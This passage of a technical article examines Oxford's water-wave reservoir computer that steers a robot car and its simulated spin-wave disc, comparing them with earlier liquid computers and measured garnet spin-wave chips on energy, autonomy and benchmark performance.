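Calculating only when the sensor readings change can also make a mistake last longer. Suppose the sensors report only whether an obstacle is present, and the readout mistakes "obstacle ahead" for "path clear". The car drives on, the readings stay the same, and nothing triggers another calculation before the collision. A timer that forces a new calculation every second or two would reduce this risk, but it would give up some of the saving from skipped calculations. Distance sensors change their readings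 as the car approaches, but they need a threshold that ignores noise without missing a slow approach. Indaco does not say how the robot detected changes or whether it had a timer.

### Counting the energy

Much of the system is still ordinary electrical equipment: the sensors, the dip controller and its motors, the LED, the camera, the image processing and the readout. *From Digital to Physical Reservoir Computing* (Visentin, Stölzle et al., 2026) calls a similar arrangement "hybrid", in which a simulated soft robot is the reservoir and the controller and readout are digital.

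An energy claim has to count all these parts because the waves themselves need almost nothing. The energy of a small water wave per unit of area is

½(ρg + σk²)A²

where A is the height of a crest above still water and the other symbols are those of the dispersion relation. For 2 cm waves with crests 0.005 mm high in the assumed 20 cm container, the total is about 7 nanojoules. A small LED running at 20 milliamps and 3 volts uses 60 millijoules in the second that the waves need to cross, or about nine million times as much. The motors, camera and image processing come on top of that. These are assumed values, but even waves a hundred times higher, which would carry ten thousand times the energy, would need only about a thousandth of what the LED uses.

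*NeuroBench* (2023), a set of benchmarks for neuromorphic hardware, requires timing and energy measurements to include the data processing before and after the main computation, because many such systems cannot work without it. This is true of the tank, which would be useless without the dip controller and the camera.

A microcontroller is the obvious baseline for the tank's energy use. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) measured small neural networks for tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and flying a drone. On a 128 MHz microcontroller, each calculation used between 0.25 and 3.67 microjoules. For each answer from the tank, the assumed LED alone would use about 16,000 times the higher figure. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ from the Oxford one, but the gap is so large that the tank is unlikely to save energy.

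In the same measurements, the calculations accounted for about 0.01% of a tiny drone's power budget at the highest load, so for simple control, even a computer that used no energy would hardly extend such a robot's battery life. More efficient hardware would matter for robots that run much larger networks, for example to interpret video, but Indaco describes no task of that size. It also gives neither a measured energy total for the water system nor a comparison with a microcontroller. The statement that event-driven operation is more efficient compares the tank only with the same tank running more often.

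### Whether the waves control the car

"Controlled by waves" can mean that the waves are one step in producing each command, or that they select the command themselves. Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, proposes a criterion for the stronger meaning. A physical computer is autonomous only if its own internal readout selects its next operation. In symbols,

xₙ₊₁ = Fₒ(xₙ), with o = C(yₙ)

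Here xₙ is the full physical state of the system at step n, and yₙ is the part of that state used as the readout. The rule C assigns an operation o to each readout state, and Fₒ is the physical change o produces. If a person or an outside device chooses o, the system may still compute, but it is not autonomous.

Dehghani developed the criterion for a droplet that bounces on a vibrating bath. Each bounce makes waves, and the waves from earlier bounces push the droplet along. In an experiment by Perrard, Fort and Couder, shifting the timing of the bounces by half a cycle made the droplet retrace its path, while its new waves erased the old ones. The system therefore writes, reads and erases a memory. It fails the criterion because the experimenters triggered the shift, but it would pass if a detector in the apparatus did so whenever the waves became strong enough.

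Dehghani published this criterion in July 2026, before the Oxford announcement, so applying it to the car requires interpretation. Whether the car meets it depends on what counts as the system. The water alone fails, because the pattern on its surface cannot choose the next dips or turn the wheels without a camera to record it and electronics to calculate the command. Dehghani says that a detector "merely observed by an external camera is not enough".

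If the system is the whole robot, including the camera and readout, it plausibly meets the criterion. The readout is then an internal physical state, stored in a chip, that selects between operations such as turning left and driving straight. But a toy car with a microcontroller and no water would meet the criterion for the same reason, so meeting it this way is not evidence about the waves. The criterion also doesn't measure computing ability. Dehghani notes that a device that only alternates between two operations forever would meet it.

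A tank without the digital readout could come closer to passing. For example, a mask in front of the screen could let more light through at points with larger weights, and a light sensor behind it would measure the weighted sum directly. Two masks, one for positive and one for negative weights, could drive a motor through a simple switch. The sensor would still be electronic, but no software would process the signal between the water and the wheels.

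There is also a good case for the looser usage. Reservoir computing by definition includes a trained readout, and Dehghani acknowledges that in standard practice this readout is often outside the reservoir. People also call a machine "computer-controlled" even though it needs sensors and motor circuits as well as the computer. In the University of Oxford Department of Physics' interview *Meet...Safeer Chenattukuzhiyil*, the group leader describes the robot as "controlled by local wave-based hardware", which doesn't rule out a role for electronics. If every command depends on the wave pattern, as Indaco's account implies, that description is accurate in the looser sense.

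It would still be accurate if the waves only passed the sensor readings along, as a cable would. Driving the same course with a retrained readout connected directly to the sensors, the baseline suggested for the recognition test, would show whether the waves do more.

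## The simulated spin-wave version, one micrometre across

Few robots could carry the water tank, and by the earlier estimate waves take about a second to cross it. The Oxford group therefore simulated a much smaller and faster reservoir, a magnetic disc one micrometre across, about a hundredth of the width of a human hair. Indaco reports that spin waves in the disc could do the same robotic recognition tasks as the water. Water waves controlled the physical car, and Indaco mentions no driving test with the disc, even in simulation.

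Indaco gives no accuracy for the disc, so the "up to 100%" result applies only to the water tank. Indaco also omits the disc's material, thickness, temperature, and number of inputs and outputs. The disc, like the tank, may only have had to pass on the sensor readings. The numbers below come from other groups' earlier simulations and from illustrations based on them.

### Magnetisation and spin waves

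Each electron has a quantum property called spin, which makes it a tiny magnet. In iron, cobalt and some other materials, the exchange interaction between neighbouring electrons lines these magnets up. Magnetisation is their total magnetic moment per unit volume. At a given temperature its strength hardly changes, so one can picture it as an arrow at every point in the material that can change direction but not length.

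When a magnetic field pulls on a tilted arrow, the arrow circles around the field direction instead of swinging straight into line, because spin carries angular momentum. A leaning top circles around the vertical in much the same way. Physicists call this precession. In a field of one tesla the arrow makes 28 billion turns a second, so in a field of 0.1 tesla one turn takes 0.36 nanoseconds.

When one arrow precesses, the exchange interaction makes its neighbours precess slightly later. They do the same to their own neighbours, so the disturbance spreads as a spin wave. The atoms stay where they are, and only the direction of the magnetisation changes.

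### The equation and how a computer solves it

The Landau-Lifshitz-Gilbert equation describes this motion. If m is the arrow, with its length set to one, then

∂m/∂t = −γ/(1 + α²) × [m × B + α m × (m × B)]

The left side is the rate at which the arrow changes. B is the effective magnetic field at that point, γ is a constant that sets the speed of precession, and α is the damping, a small number that depends on the material. The × inside the brackets is the cross product, which gives a vector at right angles to both inputs and is zero when they are parallel.

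The first term in the brackets, m × B, produces precession. It moves the arrow's tip at right angles to both the arrow and the field, so the tip circles the field at a constant tilt. The second term produces damping. With the minus sign in front, it moves the tip towards the field's direction, so the circle becomes a spiral that ends with the arrow in line with the field. Neither term changes the arrow's length.

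In a steady field, the tilt falls to 37% of its starting value after 1/(2πα) turns, where α is the damping. *Universal scaling between wave speed and size enables nanoscale high-performance reservoir computing* (Iihama, Koike and colleagues, 2023) simulates an alloy of cobalt, manganese and silicon with a damping of 0.0005, which gives about 320 turns. A damping of 0.1 would give fewer than two.

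Most of the difficulty lies in B, because it depends on all the other arrows. Vansteenkiste, Leliaert and colleagues (2014), in *The design and verification of Mumax3*, describe how an open-source program calculates it. B includes the field that the experimenter applies, the stray field of the whole magnet, the pull of the crystal towards its preferred directions, and the exchange interaction. The program can also add a random field that represents heat. It divides the magnet into small cells with one arrow each, and the exchange part is

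B_exch = (2A/Mₛ) Σ (mᵢ − m)/Δᵢ²

where A is the stiffness of the exchange interaction, Mₛ is the strength of the magnetisation, mᵢ is the arrow in a neighbouring cell, and Δᵢ is the cell's width in that direction. The sum runs over the six nearest neighbours. It is zero if they all point the same way as the central arrow and grows when the pattern of arrows curves, so exchange flattens a magnetic ripple much as surface tension flattens a ripple on water.

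The program calculates B in every cell, uses the equation to find how each arrow is turning, updates all the arrows for a tiny time step, and repeats. To simulate an input, the researcher changes the field, current or material properties in some cells. The output is the average direction of the arrows in other cells.

The formula for exchange works only if neighbouring arrows differ by less than about 20 to 30 degrees, so the cells have to be small. With cells 5 nanometres wide, a disc one micrometre across would need about 31,000 cells in a single layer. *Spin waves propagating through a stripe magnetic domain structure* simulated a larger device, using about 720,000 cells and time steps of a trillionth of a second. Feeding in 1,100 bits at 4 nanoseconds each took 4.4 million steps to simulate 4.4 millionths of a second. Such a simulation is useful for designing a reservoir, but it is far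 too slow to be used in place of the physical device.

### From water to magnets

Spin waves spread, reflect and interfere as water waves do. *A perspective on physical reservoir computing with nanomagnetic devices* (2022) compares their interference patterns to those of water waves in a bucket. Damping makes the spin waves die away, as friction does in water, so the disc also has a fading memory.

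The wave equation is different, however. For short waves, the theory in Iihama and colleagues' preprint gives, in ordinary units,

ω = γ(B₀ + 2Ak²/Mₛ)

where B₀ is the steady field inside the film, and ω and k have the same meanings as for water waves. Very long water waves have frequencies close to zero, but no spin wave in this formula has a frequency below γB₀/2π. A sensor reading that changes a few times a second therefore cannot launch spin waves directly. Electronics have to convert it into sharp pulses or into the strength of a gigahertz signal.

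The table compares the 2 cm water waves of the earlier example with spin waves 100 nanometres long in a magnetic film, using the alloy and the applied field of 1.5 tesla that Iihama and colleagues assumed. The film's own stray field cancels most of the applied field and leaves 0.24 tesla inside. The calculation leaves out the stray fields of the waves themselves, which matter more at longer wavelengths.

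| | Water tank | Magnetic disc |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed width | 20 cm | 1 micrometre |
| Frequency | 12 Hz | 12 GHz |
| Speed of burst | 0.21 m/s | about 1 km/s |
| Time to cross | about 1 second | about 1 nanosecond |
| Decay to 37% | 5 seconds | 27 nanoseconds |
| Crossings in that time | 5 | 27 |

The disc is about a billion times faster than the tank, because it is 200,000 times narrower and its waves are about 5,000 times as fast. Other designs would have different wave speeds. Iihama and colleagues estimate 200 metres per second for long waves in their 4-nanometre-thick film and 2.4 kilometres per second for an earlier garnet device, so a wave would cross one micrometre in 5 nanoseconds in the film and 0.4 nanoseconds in the garnet. By their formula, the speed of long waves is proportional to the film's thickness and to the strength of its magnetisation, so a designer can choose the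 speed within limits.

The nonlinearity also has a different source. Because the arrow's length is fixed, tilting it sideways shortens its upright part. If mₓ and m_y are the two sideways parts, the upright part is roughly

m_z = 1 − ½(mₓ² + m_y²)

Suppose two waves each tilt the arrow by 0.1 in the same direction. Either wave alone lowers m_z by 0.005, but both together lower it by 0.02, twice the sum of the separate effects. Measuring m_z therefore provides the squaring that exclusive-or requires, even if the sideways parts only add. At larger tilts, the waves also alter one another as they travel.

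Iihama and colleagues tested this by changing what the readout received. With only mₓ, their simulated reservoir did poorly on tasks that required products of earlier inputs. Adding m_z raised performance to about the level of their main design, in which software squared mₓ before the readout added the signals. Much of the main design's nonlinearity therefore came from squaring in software.

Getting signals in and out is much harder than with water. The waves are shorter than the wavelength of visible light and oscillate 12 billion times a second, so motors and a camera would not work. Iihama and colleagues propose small electrical contacts. A current whose electron spins mostly point one way exerts a torque on the magnetisation and launches waves, which adds a third term to the equation above. A contact can also detect waves, because its electrical resistance depends on the angle between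 the film's magnetisation and that of a fixed magnetic layer. The 2021 garnet study instead proposes a layer on top of the film that would convert an input voltage into a change in the magnetisation's preferred direction, and convert the magnetisation's motion back into output voltages.

### Matching the size to the wave speed

Iihama and colleagues argue that a reservoir's size L should be comparable to vτ, where v is the wave speed and τ is how long each input lasts. If the device is much smaller than vτ, a wave reaches all the contacts almost at once, and they measure nearly the same thing. If it is much larger, the waves arrive too late for the readout to use them. The same rule roughly holds for optical-fibre reservoirs, where light travels so fast that the published examples needed hundreds of metres of fibre.

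A very simple model gave the same rule as the full theory. In it, an input at one contact produces a bell-shaped pulse at another after a delay equal to the distance between them divided by the wave speed. Performance was still best when size and speed rose in proportion, which suggests that the spread of delays matters more than any special property of magnets.

For the micromagnetic test, Iihama and colleagues simulated a square film one micrometre wide with eight contacts. They read each contact at eight moments per input, which gave 64 measurements, and also used the square of each in the readout. In one benchmark, NARMA-10, the readout has to reproduce a sequence in which each value depends on the previous ten and on a product of two inputs nine steps apart. The error was about 0.2, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. This was better than the roughly 0.35 they calculated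 for a purely linear method that remembers earlier inputs.

They also measured memory capacity, which is the sum of scores for how well the readout recovers the input from one step ago, two steps ago and so on. Each step scores at most 1. The preprint's text gives a best value of about 60, but its comparison with other devices lists 26.

As a control, Iihama and colleagues put absorbing layers between the contacts to test whether the travelling waves were responsible for the performance. The memory capacity dropped and the benchmark error rose. Indaco mentions no comparable test for either of the Oxford reservoirs.

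The 2021 garnet study simulated a larger film, 12 micrometres square, with one input electrode and 72 output electrodes. The film's magnetisation formed stripes that pointed alternately up and down, and the waves reflected from the stripes many times. The task was to compute the exclusive-or of the previous bit and an earlier one. In the best settings, the readout got all 474 test steps right when the earlier bit was up to five steps old. Accuracy fell when the readout used only 18 of the 72 outputs.

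Memory capacity alone predicted success poorly in that study. The setting with the highest memory capacity, 42, never produced fully correct exclusive-or results. Among the settings that solved exclusive-or with a bit at least four steps old, the highest capacity was 21.

For a disc one micrometre across with waves travelling at 1 kilometre per second, the scaling rule calls for a new input about every nanosecond. A robot's sensors are far slower. The ultrasonic system on the BatDeck drone, for example, needed about 30 milliseconds per measurement, long enough for a wave to cross the disc 30 million times. The spin waves from one reading would have vanished long before the next arrived. This would remove the leftover waves that can disturb recognition in the tank, but the disc could no longer combine successive readings to detect an approaching obstacle. For that, electronics would have to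 store several readings and feed them in rapidly. The robot's reaction time would then depend almost entirely on its sensors, electronics and motors, so making the reservoir a billion times faster would speed up the robot by far less.

### What a simulation may leave out

Heat is probably the most serious omission in the earlier work. The garnet simulation ran at absolute zero, and the effective field in Iihama and colleagues' simulation had no thermal part. Dale, Evans and colleagues (*Reservoir Computing with Thin-Film Ferromagnetic Devices*, 2021) also ran their main simulations at absolute zero, with films of cobalt, nickel and iron less than a fifth of a micrometre wide. They repeated one of the harder benchmarks at higher temperatures. Cobalt films up to half a nanometre thick kept their performance up to roughly 30 to 77 kelvin, but thermal noise worsened the results as the temperature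 rose towards 300 kelvin, or room temperature. The cobalt film in the main simulations was about 0.1 nanometres thick, thinner than a single layer of atoms, so no one could build it.

The Oxford disc is much wider than those films. If its contacts are also larger, thermal fluctuations should affect it less, because they partly average out over a larger volume. Indaco does not say whether the Oxford simulation included heat.

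Slow changes in temperature are a separate problem, because the readout's weights stay fixed after training. *Reproducible Reservoir Computing with Thermally Driven Superparamagnets* (2026) studied magnetic dots so small that heat alone can flip their magnetisation. The dots responded differently to the same input at different temperatures, and even small temperature shifts strongly changed how fast they responded. Spin waves don't rely on heat in this way, so a disc should be less sensitive, but its wave speed and damping would still have to stay close to what they were during training.

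Real discs also have rough edges and uneven material. Reservoir computing tolerates such defects well as long as they stay the same, because training adapts the readout to whatever the disc does. But weights trained on a perfect simulated disc would probably fail on a real one, so each disc would need its own training. This takes only one calculation once the measurements are available.

A simulation also reads the arrows directly, while a real device has to detect a small electrical signal. Suppose a contact's resistance doubles when the magnetisation of its two layers changes from parallel to opposite, and a wave tilts the film's magnetisation by 0.6 degrees. If the fixed layer is magnetised at right angles to the film's resting direction, the resistance changes by about a third of a percent. With 0.1 volts across the contact, the signal is 0.33 millivolts. If the resistance is 10,000 ohms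 and the electronics cover a range of 10 gigahertz, heat in the contact produces a random voltage of about 1.3 millivolts, four times the signal. These values are assumed, but noise could easily exceed the signal in a real device.

Because the disc is fast, the electronics could repeat each input 10,000 times at intervals of 100 nanoseconds and average the results. This would reduce the random voltage to about 0.013 millivolts. It would take one millisecond, which is still fast for a robot, but would multiply the energy per answer by 10,000.

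Another drawback is that every measuring point on a chip needs its own contact, wire and amplifier, whereas a camera records thousands of points on the water at once. The largest films in Dale and colleagues' main comparison had 225 cells, each with its own input and output. The cells were spaced 5 nanometres apart, closer than the finest wiring on commercial chips. The researchers proposed a simpler device with a five-by-five grid of contacts above the film and magnetic field sources below it.

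Nakane, Hirose and Tanaka (2022), in *Performance enhancement of a spin-wave-based reservoir computing system utilizing different physical conditions*, also increased the number of measurements, by simulating a garnet film with 120 detectors under three different magnetic fields and combining the results. The squared error on NARMA-10 fell from 0.120 with one field to 0.042 with all three. However, a robot would need either three devices or the time to run each input three times. Iihama and colleagues' error of about 0.2 is 0.04 when squared, so they reached a similar score with only eight contacts by reading each one several times per input. This saves wiring, but in one configuration the readings were 0.2 nanoseconds apart, which would require electronics that sample every contact five billion times a second.

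### The group's plans

Indaco presents the simulation as a step towards electrically controlled, solid-state processors that compute with waves at gigahertz speeds, for robots and other uses of AI. A project description from the University of Oxford Department of Physics names speech recognition as another application. Acoustic waves, which the group also plans to use, are mechanical vibrations travelling through a solid.

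NeuMag, a European fellowship project with an Oxford address, plans to combine the two kinds of wave in physical devices. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the project plans to build pairs of strongly coupled magnetic layers, drive them with acoustic waves along the surface, and test them on recognising digits and spoken words. The entry does not include the research group's name. Other laboratories have already measured physical spin-wave reservoirs.

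The university's innovation company supported the patent application and is helping the researchers look into the invention's market potential. The group leader's profile at Oxford Physics lists "a new type of AI hardware" among the patents obtained, but Indaco's September 2026 account mentions only an application.

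## Earlier computers that used liquids

In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka, two computer scientists at the University of Sussex, used motors, a lamp and a camera to compute with a tank of water. They took the idea from the "liquid computer", which Nakajima describes in *Physical reservoir computing* (2020). In this variant of the pebble example by Maass, Natschläger and Markram, sugar cubes fall into a cup of coffee while a camera films the surface. The readout can determine how many cubes fell in during the last two seconds without any memory of its own.

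### The 2003 water tank

Fernando and Sojakka called their machine the "liquid brain" and their paper "Pattern Recognition in a Bucket". Motors made waves in a small transparent tank of water above an overhead projector. The projector cast the ripples onto cardboard, where a camera filmed them. *analog computer*, an online entry about the machine, lists four LEGO motors, while Maksymov counts eight places where they made waves, so each motor may have made waves in two places. Heil (2021) explains in a blog post that software filtered the video and passed the pixels to a perceptron, a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum with a cut-off. Training changed only the perceptron's weights.

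The first task was exclusive-or, with one motor for each input. The water had four states: still, shaken from the left, shaken from the right, and shaken from both sides. For any one pixel, let

D = p₁₁ + p₀₀ − p₁₀ − p₀₁

where p₁₁ is the brightness with both motors on, p₀₀ the brightness with both off, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ the brightness with only one on. If D is zero at every pixel, no choice of weights can produce exclusive-or. Any other value shows a nonlinear response.

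Fernando and Sojakka attributed the nonlinearity to interference, but small overlapping waves add linearly. The projection is a more likely source. In the earlier illustration of two coinciding troughs, for example, D would be 0.61 times the brightness of still water. The software filter and waves steep enough to affect one another could also have contributed.

Heil quotes the researchers' own remark that adding 700 dimensions to so easy a problem was using "a machete to garnish canapes".

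The second task was to tell the spoken word "zero" from the word "one". Fernando and Sojakka used 20 recordings of each from a single speaker. They converted each recording into motor settings using a variant of the Fourier transform, which splits a sound into its component frequencies. According to Heil, the perceptron reached about 99% training accuracy on the water images and 75% directly on the speech signals.

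The 75% figure is the baseline. Both cases used the same recordings and the same type of classifier, so the difference comes from how the motors, water, light and filter changed the signal.

However, both figures are training accuracies, which overfitting can inflate. If each word lasted one second, a camera taking five frames a second would have recorded about 200 frames across the 40 recordings, far fewer than a perceptron with 700 weights could fit. Some of the gain may therefore have come simply from the number of measurements. A stricter comparison would digitally calculate 700 fixed nonlinear combinations of the speech signal, train the same perceptron on them, and test both versions on new recordings.

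Fernando and Sojakka also studied how the water's behaviour changed as more motors ran. Maksymov reports that their measure of connectivity between points in the tank rose in steps, which they attributed to the motors' different positions. The water did not become chaotic even with all the motors on, which makes its response more likely to be repeatable.

### Robots steered by chemical waves

Adamatzky (2018), in *The dry history of liquid computers*, dates the first "liquid brain for robots" to 2003. The liquid was a Belousov–Zhabotinsky mixture, in which waves of oxidation travel through a thin layer. Adamatzky, De Lacy Costello and Melhuish describe the robot's controller as the "first-ever" of its kind to work on board a mobile robot. They started waves by touching the edge of the layer with silver. The robot calculated the direction of the silver from snapshots of the waves and drove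 towards it.

Chemical waves are strongly nonlinear even without optics. When two meet head-on, both disappear, because the mixture behind each front needs time to recover before it can react again. The robot's output stage differed from Oxford's. Adamatzky and colleagues describe analysing the shape of the waves and do not mention weights trained on examples, so although a liquid controlled the robot, it is unclear whether the system was a reservoir computer.

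In another experiment, a robotic hand and a dish of the same mixture formed a closed loop. The fingers set off reactions in the dish, light sensors underneath detected the waves, and a microcontroller moved the fingers in response.

Chemical waves were slow, so Adamatzky, Carmona Galán and Rodríguez Vázquez looked for a faster medium. In *Reaction-diffusion navigation robot control* (2004), they first showed how to navigate a robot with snapshots of the chemical medium, then moved the method to a silicon chip designed to process signals in a similar way. The Oxford group moved from water to a magnetic disc for the same reason, but it has only simulated the disc, whereas the 2004 work included experiments on a real chip.

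In the 1960s, engineers controlled machines with fluidic devices, in which jets deflected one another inside shaped channels. Adamatzky lists missile and aircraft control and lung ventilators among their uses. In a 1963 design by Hobbs that computed exclusive-or, a jet that entered through either input alone left by one exit, while two jets together merged and left by another. Those channels had to be designed for that one function, whereas the 2003 tank served for both exclusive-or and speech without anyone shaping the water for either task.

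### Nonlinear liquids, mostly in simulation

Several later designs relied on stronger nonlinearity in the liquid itself. In 2015 Nakajima and Aoyagi studied the memory of a reservoir based on Faraday waves, which form on a liquid in a vertically vibrating container. Maksymov explains that the surface stays flat until the vibration exceeds a critical strength, and that the waves then oscillate at half the vibration's frequency. A linear liquid's response would grow in proportion to the vibration and keep the same frequency.

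In 2021 Goto, Nakajima and Notsu simulated a reservoir computer that used fluid flowing past a cylinder. The input changed the speed of the incoming flow, and the readout used the velocity and pressure at points behind the cylinder. The reservoir retained the most information about earlier inputs at about the flow speed where the cylinder began to shed a regular trail of vortices. The nonlinearity came from the flow carrying its own vortices along, which changes their later motion.

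In 2022, Maksymov, Pototsky and Suslov simulated 125 gas bubbles in water. A sound wave carried the input, and the readout combined the sound that each bubble scattered. Bubbles don't expand and contract in exact proportion to the pressure, but the researchers kept the sound weak so that the response stayed repeatable. They tested the system on forecasting a chaotic signal and compared it with a software reservoir of 125 neurons. In the first millisecond, the bubbles' mean squared error was about 0.05, roughly a hundred times that of the software. Maksymov also gives an error of about 0.005 for both systems over the full two milliseconds. The two figures for the bubbles can't both be right, because an average error of 0.05 over half the test means an average of at least 0.025 over the whole test.

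The 2023 shallow-water gate by Marcucci, Caramazza and Shrivastava was also a simulation, and its camera was only part of the proposed hardware. They suggested a square container 10 cm wide with water 1 cm deep, and a camera taking 1,000 frames a second. Long waves in water that shallow travel at about 0.31 metres per second, so they would cross the container in a third of a second. The simulation used the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which Maksymov writes as

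∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x + β ∂³u/∂x³ = 0

where u is the velocity of the wave at position x and time t, and β sets how strongly waves of different lengths spread apart. The nonlinearity is in the second term. If two waves v and w overlap, so that u = v + w, the term becomes

v ∂v/∂x + w ∂w/∂x + ∂(vw)/∂x

The last part contains the product of the two waves and is zero wherever only one is present. It therefore does in the water what squaring did in the earlier exclusive-or example.

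Small periodic waves carried the two inputs and collided with a soliton, a single hump that keeps its shape because the equation's steepening and spreading effects balance. The readout recorded the wave over time at one point in the middle of the container and took a weighted sum of these values. The task was XNOR, which, like exclusive-or, has only four cases. The equation also leaves out friction and waves reflected from the walls, both of which a 10 cm container would have.

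In *Optimization of a Hydrodynamic Computational Reservoir through Evolution* (2023), Pierro, Heiney and colleagues tuned a simulated shallow-water reservoir with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many settings, keeps the better ones and varies them. The algorithm adjusted how inputs were converted into wave height or frequency and when the readout sampled the water. The evolved settings made the XNOR cases easier to separate than settings chosen by hand did. The nonlinearity still came from the water, and the readout remained linear. This tuning is compatible with reservoir computing, since Nakajima calls it a misconception that experimenters may never adjust the reservoir itself. However, it makes the method less simple, because each new setting requires another run of the water.

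### Forecasting with a flowing film

Maksymov's review describes a 2023 reservoir computer that used real water. A pump sent a film of water about 1 mm thick down a metal plate tilted by 3°. A microcontroller encoded the input by varying the pump's flow, and these changes produced solitary waves on the film. The water contained a fluorescent substance, and an ultraviolet lamp made the waves visible to a camera.

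Solitons of the Korteweg–de Vries equation pass through one another almost unchanged, but two waves on a film can merge into one. Merging provides nonlinearity, since the resulting wave differs from the sum of the two. Maksymov also attributes the film's good memory to merging, because the effect of one wave persists while the next few arrive. The experimenters took measurements either by sampling one pixel repeatedly or by using many pixels across the plate, and both methods worked about equally well. The readout was again a weighted sum.

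The test signal was the Mackey–Glass series, a standard chaotic signal x(t) that follows

dx/dt = 0.2 x(t − 17)/(1 + x(t − 17)¹⁰) − 0.1 x(t)

The first term depends on the signal's value 17 time units earlier, growing with that value up to about 0.8 and then falling steeply. The second term pulls the signal back towards zero. A good forecast therefore needs both memory and nonlinearity.

After training, the film had to run freely, with each forecast becoming the next input. This is harder than predicting one step at a time from the true signal because an error goes back into the reservoir and can grow, much as a steering error changes a car's next sensor readings. Maksymov reports that the film, with 40 measurements, forecast about as accurately as a software reservoir with 40 neurons.

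Comparing the water with software of the same size fairly tests whether the water can work as a reservoir, but not whether it is useful in practice, because software can easily be larger. Maksymov runs a software reservoir with 3,000 neurons as an ordinary demonstration, while technical limits kept the film at 40. According to the review, about 200 should be enough to forecast at least the first five oscillations very accurately, but this is an extrapolation. The pump would also limit any robot, because it could follow signals only up to about five cycles a second.

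### Oscillating particles

In 2026 Heuthe, Seemann, Tovey and Bechinger, at the universities of Konstanz and Stuttgart, used microscopic particles in a liquid as the reservoir. According to AlphaGalileo's *A computer made of particles oscillating in a liquid*, the input data made several hundred particles oscillate. Each particle moved the liquid around it, and the flow pushed its neighbours. The readout combined selected features of the particles' movement.

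The release attributes the computation to this collective motion. In a slow, viscous liquid, the flow is proportional to the force driving it, but a particle's push on its neighbour depends on the distance between them, which changes as they move. The response can therefore be nonlinear even without steep waves.

The reservoir predicted chaotic series "with high accuracy" and detected very subtle anomalies in its input, but the release gives no error figures. The release suggests seismic measurements and climate records as possible uses, and describes the apparatus as a "laboratory model system only". It also says the team was first to demonstrate reservoir computing in a microscopic many-particle system. That wording should be read with care, because Gnamma's newsletter *liquid computer* describes another reservoir in which colliding particles suspended in a liquid do the computing.

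### What the Oxford group added

The Oxford tank has the same basic design as the one from 2003. Both use motor-driven water waves, a camera, a trained output stage and ordinary parts. The tanks differ mainly in how the input enters them. Oxford's actuators dip at controlled times, whereas Fernando and Sojakka switched their motors on and off for exclusive-or and varied the motors' frequency for speech.

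A larger difference is how the output was used. In 2003 it was only a label, and the flowing film and the particles produced forecasts. Oxford's output moved a physical car in real time, which none of these reservoirs did. Oxford was not the first to steer a robot with waves in a liquid, because the chemical robot had already done so. Indaco doesn't claim otherwise, calling the work "a new way" to control a robot. It is safer to say that Oxford extended the use of the water-wave reservoir, with its trained readout, from recognition to driving.

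Event-driven operation is a smaller step. In the 2003 tests, the experimenters decided when to send in a recording, whereas a change in the Oxford robot's surroundings started the calculation. The Oxford system needs a rule for when the actuators should dip, but the water computes in the same way as in the 2003 tests.

The spin-wave simulation addresses a more basic objection to water. Nakajima points out that once researchers know the function a physical reservoir computes, they can run it on an ordinary computer, so the physical version needs some other advantage, such as speed, size or energy use. Nakajima's example for water is that the computer would tolerate getting wet. Devices based on electron spin are small and fast, and they also withstand radiation well. Other groups had already simulated spin-wave reservoirs on standard benchmarks, so Oxford's addition is the robot's obstacle-recognition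 task.

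## Wave-based chips that have been built and measured

Oxford's magnetic disc exists only in simulation, but other groups have sent real waves through solid devices and measured the output. Researchers at Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) have done some of the most detailed work, using a crystal of yttrium iron garnet, a magnetic insulator in which spin waves die away slowly.

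### Spin waves in a garnet crystal

In *Experimental Demonstration of High-Performance Physical Reservoir Computing with Nonlinear Interfered Spin Wave*, Namiki, Nishioka and colleagues (2022) laid four metal antennas on the crystal, two to launch waves and two to detect them. The gaps between antennas were 30 micrometres, thirty times the width of Oxford's simulated disc. A voltage pulse in a launching antenna creates a brief magnetic field, which makes the magnetisation underneath precess. The precession spreads as a spin wave and induces a voltage when it passes a detecting antenna. An oscilloscope records this voltage.

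To test for nonlinearity, the group recorded the waves from each launching antenna alone, added the two recordings, and compared the sum with a recording made while both antennas were on. The sum differed from that recording, so the waves had combined nonlinearly.

The best-known task was recognising handwritten digits from a standard set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The researchers reduced each image's 784 pixels to black and white and split them into 196 groups of four. A group can have only 16 patterns, from 0000 to 1111, so they sent one train of pulses for each pattern through the crystal and recorded the voltage at a chosen moment after each train. They then replaced every group in every image with the voltage for its pattern. Software passed the voltages through an S-shaped curve, and the readout took ten weighted sums of the results, one per digit.

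The best score was 89.6%. However, the crystal never received a whole image, and waves from different parts of a digit never met. It turned four pixels at a time into one number, which a table with 16 entries could also do. Namiki and colleagues don't report the natural baseline, which is the same readout with 16 numbers chosen in software. Interference didn't improve the score. One launching antenna alone reached 89.6%, the other alone reached 89.47%, and both together reached 89.31%. With 10,000 test images, chance makes each score uncertain by about 0.3 percentage points, so the three are effectively equal.

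The forecasting tasks were a better test, because there the crystal processed a continuous series of inputs. In one of them the readout had to reproduce

d(k) = 0.4 d(k−1) + 0.4 d(k−1) d(k−2) + 0.6 u(k)³ + 0.1

where u(k) is a random input at step k and d(k) is the target. The error on new data was 8.37 × 10⁻⁵. For NARMA-2, which is the same equation with the previous input u(k−1) in place of u(k), it was 1.81 × 10⁻². Both were the lowest of any experimental physical reservoir, according to MANA's *High-performance Physical Reservoir Computing with Multi-detection Chaotic Spin Wave Interference* (2023), a summary from the NIMS centre where the group works.

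The errors on these two nearly identical tasks differ by a factor of about 200, and much of the gap comes from how they are scaled. The first score compares the error with the square of the target. The second, which is more informative, compares it with the target's variance. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the target stays close to 0.23, so its mean square is about 85 times its variance.

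On the harder NARMA-10 task, the crystal's squared error was 0.243, lower than the 0.37 of an earlier magnetic device. But Iihama and colleagues' simulated film had an error of about 0.04, and the purely linear method they used for comparison had an error of about 0.12. If the two groups defined the task the same way, the crystal did worse than a method with memory but no nonlinearity.

The best setting depended on the task. The crystal did best on NARMA-10 with a new input every 20 nanoseconds and a memory capacity of 27, and best on NARMA-2 with a new input every 5 nanoseconds and a capacity of 13. Reading both detectors instead of one lowered the errors in every case. Interference lowered the errors on NARMA-2, but did not lower them on NARMA-10 when only one detector was read.

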